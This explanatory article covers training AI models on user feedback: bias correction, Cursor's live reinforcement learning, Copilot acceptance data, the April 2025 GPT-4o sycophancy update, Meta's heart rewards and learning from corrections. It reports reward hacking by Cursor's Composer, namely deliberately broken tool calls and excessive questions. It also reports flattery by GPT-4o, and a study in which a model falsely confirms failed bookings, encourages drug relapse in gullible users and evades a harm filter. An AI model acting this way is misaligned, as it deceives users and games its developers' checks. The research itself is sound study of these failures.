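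The model assumes that the platform wants only to make users happy, so the problem would remain even if the company didn't care about profit. But it doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs on real platforms. Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to stop watching may also be more valuable. The wasted items differ from repaired and unnoticed failures, since the user may realise the visit has gone on too long but stay anyway. The log can count this as a success, as it can when an Alexa customer lets the wrong song play.

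### Feedback loops and inverse propensity weighting

Recommender systems also influence which data they collect. Users mostly react to items the system has shown them, and developers train the next version on those reactions. A song that gets a few extra plays by chance may get more recommendations, which bring it still more plays. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney and colleagues, 2017) found in simulations that such feedback loops made users' behaviour more alike without a corresponding gain in how much they benefited. The loops also increased the systems' influence on which items users consumed.

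Inverse propensity weighting is a common way to correct for unequal exposure. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel and colleagues, 2016) applied it to recommender systems. The method weights each piece of feedback by one divided by its propensity, which is the probability of observing it. A rating from someone who seldom rates items therefore also stands in for similar people who gave no rating.

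Let yᵢ be the rating that person i would give, pᵢ the probability that they give it, and oᵢ a variable that is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. With n people, the estimated average is

Estimate = (1/n) · Σ oᵢyᵢ/pᵢ

The average value of oᵢ is pᵢ, so the two cancel and the expected value of the estimate is (1/n) · Σ yᵢ, which is what the average rating would be if everyone had given one.

For example, a streaming service wants to know what 1,000 viewers think of a horror film:

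| | Horror fans | Other viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 500 | 500 |
| Rating each would give | 5 | 2 |
| Probability of giving a rating | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ratings received | 400 | 100 |
| Weight of each rating | 1.25 | 5 |

The plain average of the 500 ratings is 4.4. The weighted total is 400 × 5 × 1.25 + 100 × 2 × 5 = 3,500, and dividing it by 1,000 gives the true average, 3.5. Developers can apply the same weights to a model's prediction errors during training, as *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes.

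The method needs the correct propensities, and *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes how to obtain them as an open problem. If the service wrongly believed that other viewers gave ratings with probability 0.4, the estimate would be 3.0. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) adds that the estimates can vary a lot by chance. If only 2% of other viewers gave ratings, the service would expect ten ratings from them, each with a weight of 50, and one rating more or less would change the average by 0.1. If the system never shows a film, the propensity is zero and there are no ratings to weight. Developers can avoid zero propensities by occasionally showing items at random.

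Weighting can also estimate a recommendation's effect, since people often find things without one. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) bases the weights on the probability of showing the recommendation for people who saw it, and the probability of not showing it for those who didn't. Suppose the service recommends the horror film to 80% of fans and 20% of other viewers. With a recommendation, the share who watch it rises from 80% to 90% among fans and from 10% to 20% among the others, so the effect is 10 percentage points in both groups.

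In the raw data, 76% of the people who saw the recommendation watched the film, compared with 24% of those who didn't. Most of this 52-point gap arises because the service showed the recommendation to fans. After weighting, the shares are 55% and 45%, so the recommendation adds 10 percentage points.

### What weighting does not correct

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for bias in which outcomes developers observe, but it assumes each recorded outcome is correct. In the first section's example, a model produced a good output 60% of the time, but users' repairs and unnoticed flaws raised its apparent success rate to 96%. If satisfied users were more likely to answer a survey, weighting could correct for the missing answers. The corrected rate would still be 96%, because users would still report outputs they had repaired, or whose flaws they had missed, as successes.

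The same limit applies to search and recommendation. Weighting a click by the chance that the user looked at that position doesn't remove trust bias, since the students in Joachims's study looked at the top two results about equally but still favoured the first. When someone finds the right page on the third attempt, the final click is weighted by where the page appeared, not by the work of rewording the query. When the chess fan skips comedy, even a perfect estimate of how often the system showed it to her wouldn't reveal that she likes it.

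Estimating the causal effect doesn't separate the model's work from the user's either. A company could give a coding assistant to a random half of its programmers and measure how many more tasks they finished than the other half. That would show the benefit of having the assistant, but the finished tasks would include tasks where programmers had repaired its code. To give the model less credit for repaired outputs, developers would first have to know which ones users had repaired, and they can't learn that from propensities for exposure or ratings.

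## Training on live ratings and accepted edits

Some companies now train their models on live feedback within hours of collecting it, but weighting the feedback cannot separate good outputs from ones that users repaired. Users' repairs are only one reason such training can go wrong. A model can also learn to win approval by flattering or misleading the people who rate it, or learn to avoid being scored if the training data leave out some of its failures. These problems need different remedies. For example, recording users' repairs does not address flattery, because users who approve an output that flatters them have not repaired it.

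### From a reaction to a new model in five hours

Composer is the model behind Cursor's coding agent. Its main training takes place in simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks that imitate real sessions, with rewards for correct and concise code. A simulation can reproduce the programmer's computer quite faithfully, but not the programmer. To narrow this gap, Cursor also trains Composer on its customers' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

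1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and the editor records how users respond to it.
2. Cursor's software turns these responses, which cover billions of tokens of text and code, into rewards.
3. The training system adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, a benchmark built from its own engineers' coding sessions.
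5. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several versions in a day. Short cycles help because policy gradient methods work best on data from the model they are updating. Older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, this training raised the rate at which the agent's edits persisted in the codebase by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the time users waited for a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no baseline rates, sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how much these gains matter in practice.

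They also describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers want. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learnt to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing some task. A genuine attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken tool call has no effect on training. Each failure makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely, and broken calls, which nothing discourages, take their place. This happens because broken calls are missing from the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples. A broken call here would then earn −1, which is worse than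 the −0.6 average for a genuine attempt.

In the second hack, Composer avoided penalties by not editing. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it learnt to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that Composer was always rewarded for asking more, and it edited code less and less often. Engineers noticed the decline and changed the reward. Missing data is again the main cause, because nobody can reject code that the model never wrote. Users probably compensated too, since a programmer who answers three needless questions has done extra work that the reward did not count.

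Cursor's completion model, Tab, can also avoid rejection by showing no suggestion, which earns a reward of 0. Here the engineers intended this, because unwanted suggestions distract people. Jackson and colleagues report that after live training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab mainly stopped showing suggestions that users would have rejected. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that Tab writes better code, and the data doesn't record good suggestions that Tab withholds. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of decision in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, using data from 535 programmers. They could avoid showing many suggestions that programmers would have rejected, but found that using acceptance as the reward for this choice can lower the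 quality of the suggestions programmers see.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because an error at any step between the user and the reward can become a loophole. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each hack serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

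That condition is essential, and the two hacks are weak evidence that users enforce it. If users' objections had reached the reward, Composer would not have learnt either behaviour. Engineers caught the excessive questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, a check that doesn't rely on users' judgement.

Silent correction is a harder test for the argument because the user sees the flaw but doesn't object. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around its models. One is "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals. The other uses a language model to read the user's next message, and counts a pasted error report against the agent and a move to the next feature in its favor.

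Keep Rate catches many repairs because it falls when the user deletes faulty lines or has the agent rewrite them. Baumann and colleagues note that agents typically overwrite their own code after the user has pushed back. But the programmer in the invoice example fixed the date function by adding two lines, so all eight of the assistant's lines would remain and Keep Rate would be 100%. She would then move on to her next task, which would also count as success under the second measure. An edit can therefore persist because the programmer repaired it. This is an inference from how the measures work. Cursor doesn't say in either account how often this happens, or exactly how persistence enters Composer's reward.

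If 80 of every 100 edits persist, the A/B test's relative increase of 2.28% means about two more do. These could be good edits in place of bad ones, flawed edits that programmers patched instead of replacing, or flawed edits that nobody examined closely. A general improvement in users' skill can't explain the difference, because an A/B test compares two groups over the same period. A change in how the model writes could still explain it, if the change made flaws easier to patch or harder to spot. The drop in dissatisfied messages makes a real improvement more likely but doesn't rule out the other explanations, since programmers who patch or overlook a flaw don't complain either.

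Unnoticed failures may be the bigger concern for coding agents. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, using Cursor's own usage data, that the share of developers who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% within a month in 2026. Some of them may review the code later, but those who don't will leave more flawed edits in place, so the persistence rate will rise even if the model hasn't changed. Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an invoice that fails at the end of the month comes far too late to be counted. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result, but that result may also contain more of the user's own work.

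Code that is later modified was not necessarily flawed, either. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) classified the commits that later modified agents' code and found that only 35.6% were corrections, compared with 32.5% for human code. A reward that treats every modification as a failure would be wrong about most of them. The study also found that code from closely supervised agents such as Copilot and Codex lasted longer than human code, but only when each set of proposed changes counted once, whatever its size.

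### What programmers do after accepting a suggestion

Research on GitHub Copilot gives some idea of how much work users do after accepting a suggestion. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users with their logs. These users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. The table shows what later happened to the accepted suggestions, averaged across users.

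| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Unchanged or mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

Users changed a third of accepted suggestions within 30 seconds and more than half within ten minutes. The acceptance rate was still the best predictor of how productive users felt, with a correlation of 0.24, while the share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged after ten minutes had zero correlation with it. GitHub's researchers suggest that a rough template can be as useful as a perfect but obvious line of code.

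This is a reasonable defence of using acceptance to measure whether a tool helps, although a correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the variation in users' answers. When acceptance is used as a reward, a template scores as high as finished code, so the model isn't trained to save the user the remaining work. The researchers warn against optimising acceptance blindly. Cutting each suggestion in half and showing the parts one after the other would roughly double acceptances without helping anyone.

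Length affects acceptance in practice too. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reports that developers at the software company ZoomInfo accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of its lines. If both figures are shares of what Copilot proposed, the accepted suggestions were about 40% shorter than average. This fits the concern that led GitHub to stop relying on acceptance alone, but rewarding length has the opposite risk. An early version of GitHub's newer completion model favoured long completions and padded them with comments until engineers added a penalty. GitHub describes its rewards as covering quality, relevance and helpfulness, so the padding may not have involved live feedback.

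These logs don't record how long programmers spend checking suggestions. *Reading Between the Lines*, a 2022 Microsoft study (not the later study of developers' chat messages with the same main title), measured this. Each of 21 programmers worked on a task with Copilot for up to about 20 minutes, then watched a recording and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. They spent 22.4% of the time checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and about a third of it checking or editing them.

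Programmers often accepted a suggestion first and checked it afterwards, for instance to see what Copilot would write next. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked before accepting. The average checking time for the suggestions accepted first rose from 3 to 15 seconds when the researchers included checking done after acceptance. The researchers concluded that postponed checking inflates acceptance rates, and recommended measuring how many suggestions survive for some period, such as ten minutes.

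The recordings also show users adapting their prompts. One participant wrote a comment asking for the position of the largest value in a table, but Copilot's code returned the value itself. The participant reworded the comment and accepted the next suggestion. Of 59 such efforts to find a working prompt, 81% ended with an accepted suggestion. A reward based on single suggestions would correctly treat the first attempt as a rejection, but a measure based only on how the effort ended would not count that rejection.

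Liang and colleagues found that developers tended either to keep an accepted completion largely intact or to remove it altogether, and that 31% of accepted completions were gone within 15 minutes. Persistence measures detect deletion easily, so they should catch the most common response to bad code. In 36% of cases, less than 5% of the final code was the developer's own addition. The other 64% contained more added code, some of it repairs and some of it ordinary further work. No one has separated the two, so it is unclear how often a repair leaves the model's code in place.

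Acceptance also depends on the person. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted more in the past or used an older version of the editor. Such differences mostly add noise to training. They could do more harm where the model decides when to show suggestions, because it could earn a higher reward by showing more of them to people who accept almost anything.

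### Replies that keep people talking

Chatbot users don't press Tab to accept a reply, so researchers have looked for other signs of approval. In 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot on a public website, where visitors could rate its messages (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023). Pang, Roller and colleagues ignored the ratings and used only what people wrote next (*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, 2023).

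They took 3.1 million of the bot's messages and labelled each one good or bad using simple rules, such as whether the user replied at all, replied at length or replied with joy. For each rule, they trained a classifier to predict the label. BlenderBot then wrote 20 possible replies to a message, and the classifier picked the highest-scoring one. Crowd workers compared the chosen replies with the original bot's, and a language model checked them for undesirable qualities. The second column shows the percentage of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost.

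| Rule for a good message | Lead over original bot | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Reply is not negative and has at least 5 words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Reply is positive and has at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Reply is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

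Only the leads for long replies and joyful replies were significant at the 5% level. Choosing replies by the bot's own probabilities, without user feedback, gave a lead of 3 points, so not all of the gain came from learning what people liked.

The rule that rewarded any reply made the bot more controversial and no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot provoked people into answering. The rule also counts user compensation as approval. When someone writes "No, I meant the film", they have replied, so the answer they are correcting counts as good. The rule also penalizes an answer that satisfies someone completely and ends the conversation. Requiring replies of at least 20 words doesn't remove the problem, since a detailed correction or an angry complaint can be that long.

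Rewarding joy is closer to approval-seeking, and here it improved the bot on every measure in the table. Pang and colleagues caution that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. Their method has less room than reinforcement learning to exploit the classifier's mistakes, because it can only choose among replies that BlenderBot would have written anyway.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

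OpenAI used ratings in full-scale training for an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to restore the previous version three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines many reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

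A helpful extra signal can still make training favor flattery if it has too much weight. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5w and 0.7 + 0.9w. The honest answer has the higher total when w is below 0.25. Above that, training favors the flattering answer, even though the honest one scores higher on the primary signal.

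GPT-4o's sycophancy was approval-seeking. People who gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up had not rescued it by rewording or editing. Some will have believed bad advice without noticing the failure, while others may have recognised the flattery and enjoyed it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A rating given seconds after an answer can't reflect how the advice turned out.

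OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop it. The offline evaluations looked good but did not measure sycophancy specifically, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive numbers. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had gone into the reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing a fault in those ratings. RLinf's guide to training on code completions has the same weakness, because it uses acceptance as the reward and then recommends deploying the new model if its acceptance rate is higher.

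The episode partly supports Cursor's argument about real users. OpenAI's monitoring, which included user feedback, had made the problem clear by the Sunday after the release, but the users in the earlier A/B test had not exposed it. OpenAI has since said it will treat sycophancy and similar behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good.

The evidence that ratings caused the change is limited. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the ratings signal.

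### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison for a similar signal, the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. They trained a reward model to predict from a conversation whether the latest message would receive a heart. Its average scores predicted changes in hearts well across ten versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes.

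The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered about a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

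Only about one message in a thousand received a heart before the change, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The increase came with a substantial drop in helpfulness as paid annotators would judge it.

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The most strongly trained version therefore began to say goodbye for no reason, and it answered a series of meaningless messages with repeated farewells. Even the version with a weight of 0.1 replied to one user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both of Meta's versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, because a question kept the conversation from reaching the friendly ending that earns a heart. Cursor's Composer asked too many questions, because asking one avoided a penalty in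 its reward.

Approval-seeking explains the cheerful tone and the farewells, but the training data also had a large gap. Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart as 0, including good answers to people who never use emojis, bad answers, and answers that people had to fix themselves. Proper refusals of harmful requests, which users rarely like, were also labelled 0. The reward model sometimes penalised these refusals, and it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Compensation has little direct effect on such a reward, because a heart mostly reflects tone. The signal contains very little information about whether the user had to do extra work.

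Han and colleagues consider the version with a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance. They also suggest combining the rewards differently, so that hearts count only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. A farewell could then earn a reward at the end of a conversation, but not in reply to a greeting.

### When the model can mislead its raters

A model might learn worse behavior than flattery and farewells if deceiving users earned higher ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users because an experiment on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on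 the highest- and lowest-rated conversations.

In one of their four settings, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The user was therefore unlikely to notice the failure unless the model admitted it. Users tended to give bad ratings when it did, and over several rounds the model learnt to report that the booking had succeeded. This raised apparent success, S, by lowering d, the chance that the user notices a flaw, while the actual success rate stayed at zero. A real customer would discover the missing booking at the airport, long after giving the rating.

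In another setting, users described a harmful impulse, such as a wish to take drugs again, and rated the model highly if it encouraged them to act on it. Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user would reward this, so they made only some users "gameable" and described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learnt to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

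Two countermeasures helped less than the researchers expected. Adding standard safety data improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model learnt to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This behaviour was harder for the second model to detect.

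These experiments show what training on ratings can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made the simulated users gameable. Larger models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly, but all the models tested are far weaker than current ones. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes a model that was too agreeable in general and does not indicate that the model singled out vulnerable people.

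This kind of targeting would be hard to find in deployment feedback. If a model harmed only the 2% of users who reward it for doing so, 98% of conversations would look normal, and the rest would have unusually good ratings. In the experiment with 2% gameable users, the trained model scored no differently from the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

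## Learning from what users say when they correct a model

Ratings and accepted edits give developers little information about what was wrong with an output. Users often supply that information when they object to an answer or reword a request, and several training methods use it to teach the model about the flaw.

Suppose the programmer from the invoice example works in a chat window. She asks for a function that returns the date one month after an invoice, and the model's first version adds one to the month without changing the day. She replies that an invoice from 31 January now falls due on 31 February, and that the function should use the last day of the month in such cases. The second version does this. She says that it works and asks for a quarterly version. A log of outcomes would show one success, but the conversation can also supply training examples, and different training methods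 take different examples from it.

### Five training examples from one conversation

The simplest method labels the first version as bad. A language model marks an answer as undesirable if the user's next message expresses dissatisfaction, and as desirable if it expresses praise. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can train on these labels directly because, unlike DPO, it doesn't need two answers to the same request. The trained model becomes less likely to write the faulty function, but the label has no information about the end of the month.

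In regeneration, a model, often a stronger one, receives the request, the first version and the complaint, and writes a new version. Developers then fine-tune the original model on the request followed by the new version, so that it learns to handle the end of the month before anyone objects. Some methods also keep the complaint in the training input. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this preserves the most information, but the model may learn to follow complaints that are wrong.

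If the programmer had repaired the code herself, her version could replace the regenerated one. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses three ways of learning from such edits. Developers can train the model to imitate the edited text, pair that text with the draft and mark it as preferred, or calculate a reward from the amount of editing.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul et al., 2024) describes ReSpect, a method in which a model reviews its own past conversations. The model reads what the user wrote after each answer and classifies it as positive, negative or, in some variants, neutral feedback. The most successful variant discards the answers that drew negative feedback and fine-tunes on the rest. Here it would discard the first version and keep the second. But the training input for the second version includes the complaint, so this example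 teaches the model to respond well to a correction, not to avoid the flaw in the first place.

A newer method finds the faulty part of the answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the model the original request again, this time with the user's next message added as a hint. The model doesn't write a new answer. It recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or piece of a word) of the old one. If x is the conversation so far, o the user's next message and yᵢ the i-th token, the training signal is

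Aᵢ = log [ P(yᵢ given x, o and the earlier tokens) / P(yᵢ given x and the earlier tokens) ]

Training makes tokens with a positive value more likely and tokens with a negative value less likely. Suppose the token that adds one to the month had a probability of 0.6 before the model saw the complaint and 0.06 after. Its value is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3. A token in the function's name, with a probability of 0.9 both times, has a value of 0, so training leaves it unchanged. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user who wanted only "YES" or "NO" complains about the answer "YES, water is wet", and training penalizes the superfluous words.

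| Method | Training input | Training output |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | First request | First version, marked as bad |
| Regeneration | First request | New version written with the complaint in view |
| Learning from edits | First request | The programmer's own version, preferred to the first version |
| ReSpect | Conversation up to and including the complaint | Second version |
| Token-level comparison | First request | First version, with a separate value for each token |

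### A game in which the method worked

Chen and colleagues tested ReSpect on a game in which a person and a model see the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The person describes three to five target shapes, usually over several messages, and the model selects or deselects shapes in response. They win if the model has selected exactly the targets within 20 turns. The model was Idefics2-8B, a small vision-language model that had trained on only 25 games between people. Over six rounds of play and retraining, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%, compared with 100% for pairs of people.

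Players could have become better at describing shapes, which would have raised the success rate even if the model hadn't improved. To check this, Chen and colleagues brought back the original model in the final round and assigned games at random. The original model won 33% of its games, so practice had hardly helped people play with it. Players did adapt in the early rounds, when their messages became shorter and their vocabulary smaller. Testing whether practice helped them with the new model in particular would have required a group of beginners for comparison.

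The 82% also includes games in which the player corrected the model along the way. On individual turns, the model did exactly what a human listener would have done 31% of the time at the start and 53% at the end. This measure is closer to a first-attempt success rate, and it rose by 22 percentage points, while the success rate for whole games rose by 51.

Variants that also trained on negative feedback from failed actions did worse than those that used only successful ones. Chen and colleagues point out that penalizing one action gives little information about which of the many others would have been right. Regeneration and learning from edits are meant to provide that information.

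The game suits the method well because the player knows the right answer and sees every selection, so few mistakes go unnoticed. Feedback was also easy to interpret. Human annotators judged that players had reacted positively or neutrally to over 90% of the actions that Idefics2-8B classed as successful, even though the model was poor at the game.

### Edits that add what the model couldn't know

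Users often know things that the model had no access to, so an edited draft can be a flawed training example even though the user has written out the right answer. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 medical consultations for which an AI system had drafted the notes. They estimate that in over 45% of the notes that clinicians edited, the clinician had added something that the model's input did not support, such as an observation that nobody had said aloud.

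Training on such edits can teach a model to make things up. Jeong and colleagues tested this with simulated edits on hospital summaries from a public dataset. Three small models drafted the summaries, and GPT-5.5 revised each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. After fine-tuning on the revised drafts, the models covered more of what clinicians considered important but were less accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma 3 4B.

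The researchers then had GPT-5.5 check each edit against the patient's records and undo any that they did not support. Training on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement in coverage with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners who compared summaries for ten patients reached similar conclusions. In eight cases, they found the original model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine.

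Filtering is harder when an edit reflects taste. GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians about 78% of the time on whether the records supported an edit, but only 52% of the time on whether it reflected a personal preference. Echo, the code-completion method that trains on whatever code ends up in the file, could learn from both unsupported edits and personal preferences. If a programmer changes code to follow a company rule that appears nowhere in the files, the model learns to guess at such rules.

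### Mixed results on real conversations

Real chats are less orderly than the game with shapes. Liu and colleagues annotated 109 conversations by hand and also examined when people praise a chatbot. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the requests before praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from people trying to get the model to break its rules, who encouraged it when it complied. In WildChat, the requests before praise were better than average, perhaps because people praised good answers to demanding questions. In both collections, the requests before praise were slightly more toxic than other requests. A developer who rewards every answer that drew praise would therefore reward some harmful ones.

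Liu and colleagues focused on complaints. They used GPT-4o-mini to find 20,000 complaints in each collection and write new answers to the requests that had led to them, with or without the complaint in view. They then fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. GPT-4 graded the fine-tuned models' answers to MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and to 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. The table shows the results for WildChat.

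| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Good and bad labels only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

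Using the content of complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench. On WildBench it scored lower than ignoring the complaints, and it left Vicuna slightly worse than before training. Results for LMSYS-Chat-1M were similar, except that Mistral's MT-Bench score didn't change. Training on new answers to random requests worked nearly as well or better, so much of the improvement over the untrained models, especially for Mistral, came simply from imitating GPT-4o-mini.

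Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on complaints learns to guess what users want but haven't said. This may help with short, vague questions but make it harder to follow the detailed instructions in WildBench. Errors in identifying the complaints may also have contributed. On conversations the researchers had annotated themselves, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

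### Were the judges at fault?

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that feedback is useful and that the usual evaluations fail to detect its benefits. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revise the answers with and without the complaint. One judge model, which could read the complaint, decided whether each revision addressed it. Another judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

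| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Problem fixed with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Cases where only the revision with the complaint fixed it | 215 | 274 |
| Judge preferred the revision with the complaint, all cases | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred it where only that revision fixed the problem | 34.0% | 54.0% |

The last two rows for Gemini 3 Flash are almost identical, so whether a revision was the only one to fix the problem made practically no difference to the judge's choice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge overlooks the fix. But the first judge determined what counted as fixed, and its decisions on real cases agreed poorly with a human's (kappa 0.24). If many of the 215 cases are mislabelled, some of the second judge's choices may have been justified.

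The experiment with planted errors is more convincing, because the researchers knew what was wrong and the first judge agreed well with a human. They had a model insert 2,000 errors into good answers, such as by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Simulated complaints raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 49% to 81% for Qwen3-8B. But when only one revision had fixed the error, the second judge often failed to choose it.

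Yet the judge preferred the original answer at least 96% of the time when the only difference was the planted error. It could recognise the errors but often overlooked them when the answers also differed in other ways. Revisions without a complaint contained more changes to tone and layout, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge favoured these. The judge also did worse on errors that Gemini 3 Flash had been unable to fix unaided, which suggests that related models miss the same errors. A developer who relies on such a judge could discard training data that corrects the mistakes the model can't find itself.

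Complaints about the planted errors helped more when they were more informative. For Qwen3-8B, explaining how to fix the error raised the success rate by 32 percentage points, describing the problem raised it by 17, and only saying that the answer was wrong raised it by 10. The gains for Gemini 3 Flash were 9, 6 and 3 points.

The reply doesn't refute the main results of Liu and colleagues. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers but didn't train a model, so they didn't test whether corrections improve answers to new requests. They also used only the 47.9% of complaints that a model considered relevant to anyone with the same question, a filter Liu and colleagues did not apply. The remaining complaints, such as a late request for a vegan recipe, may be the ones that do harm in training. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, so its bias against corrected answers would have to explain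 both the lower scores on WildBench and the higher scores on MT-Bench. That is possible, since GPT-4 may miss more on difficult requests, but nobody has tested it.

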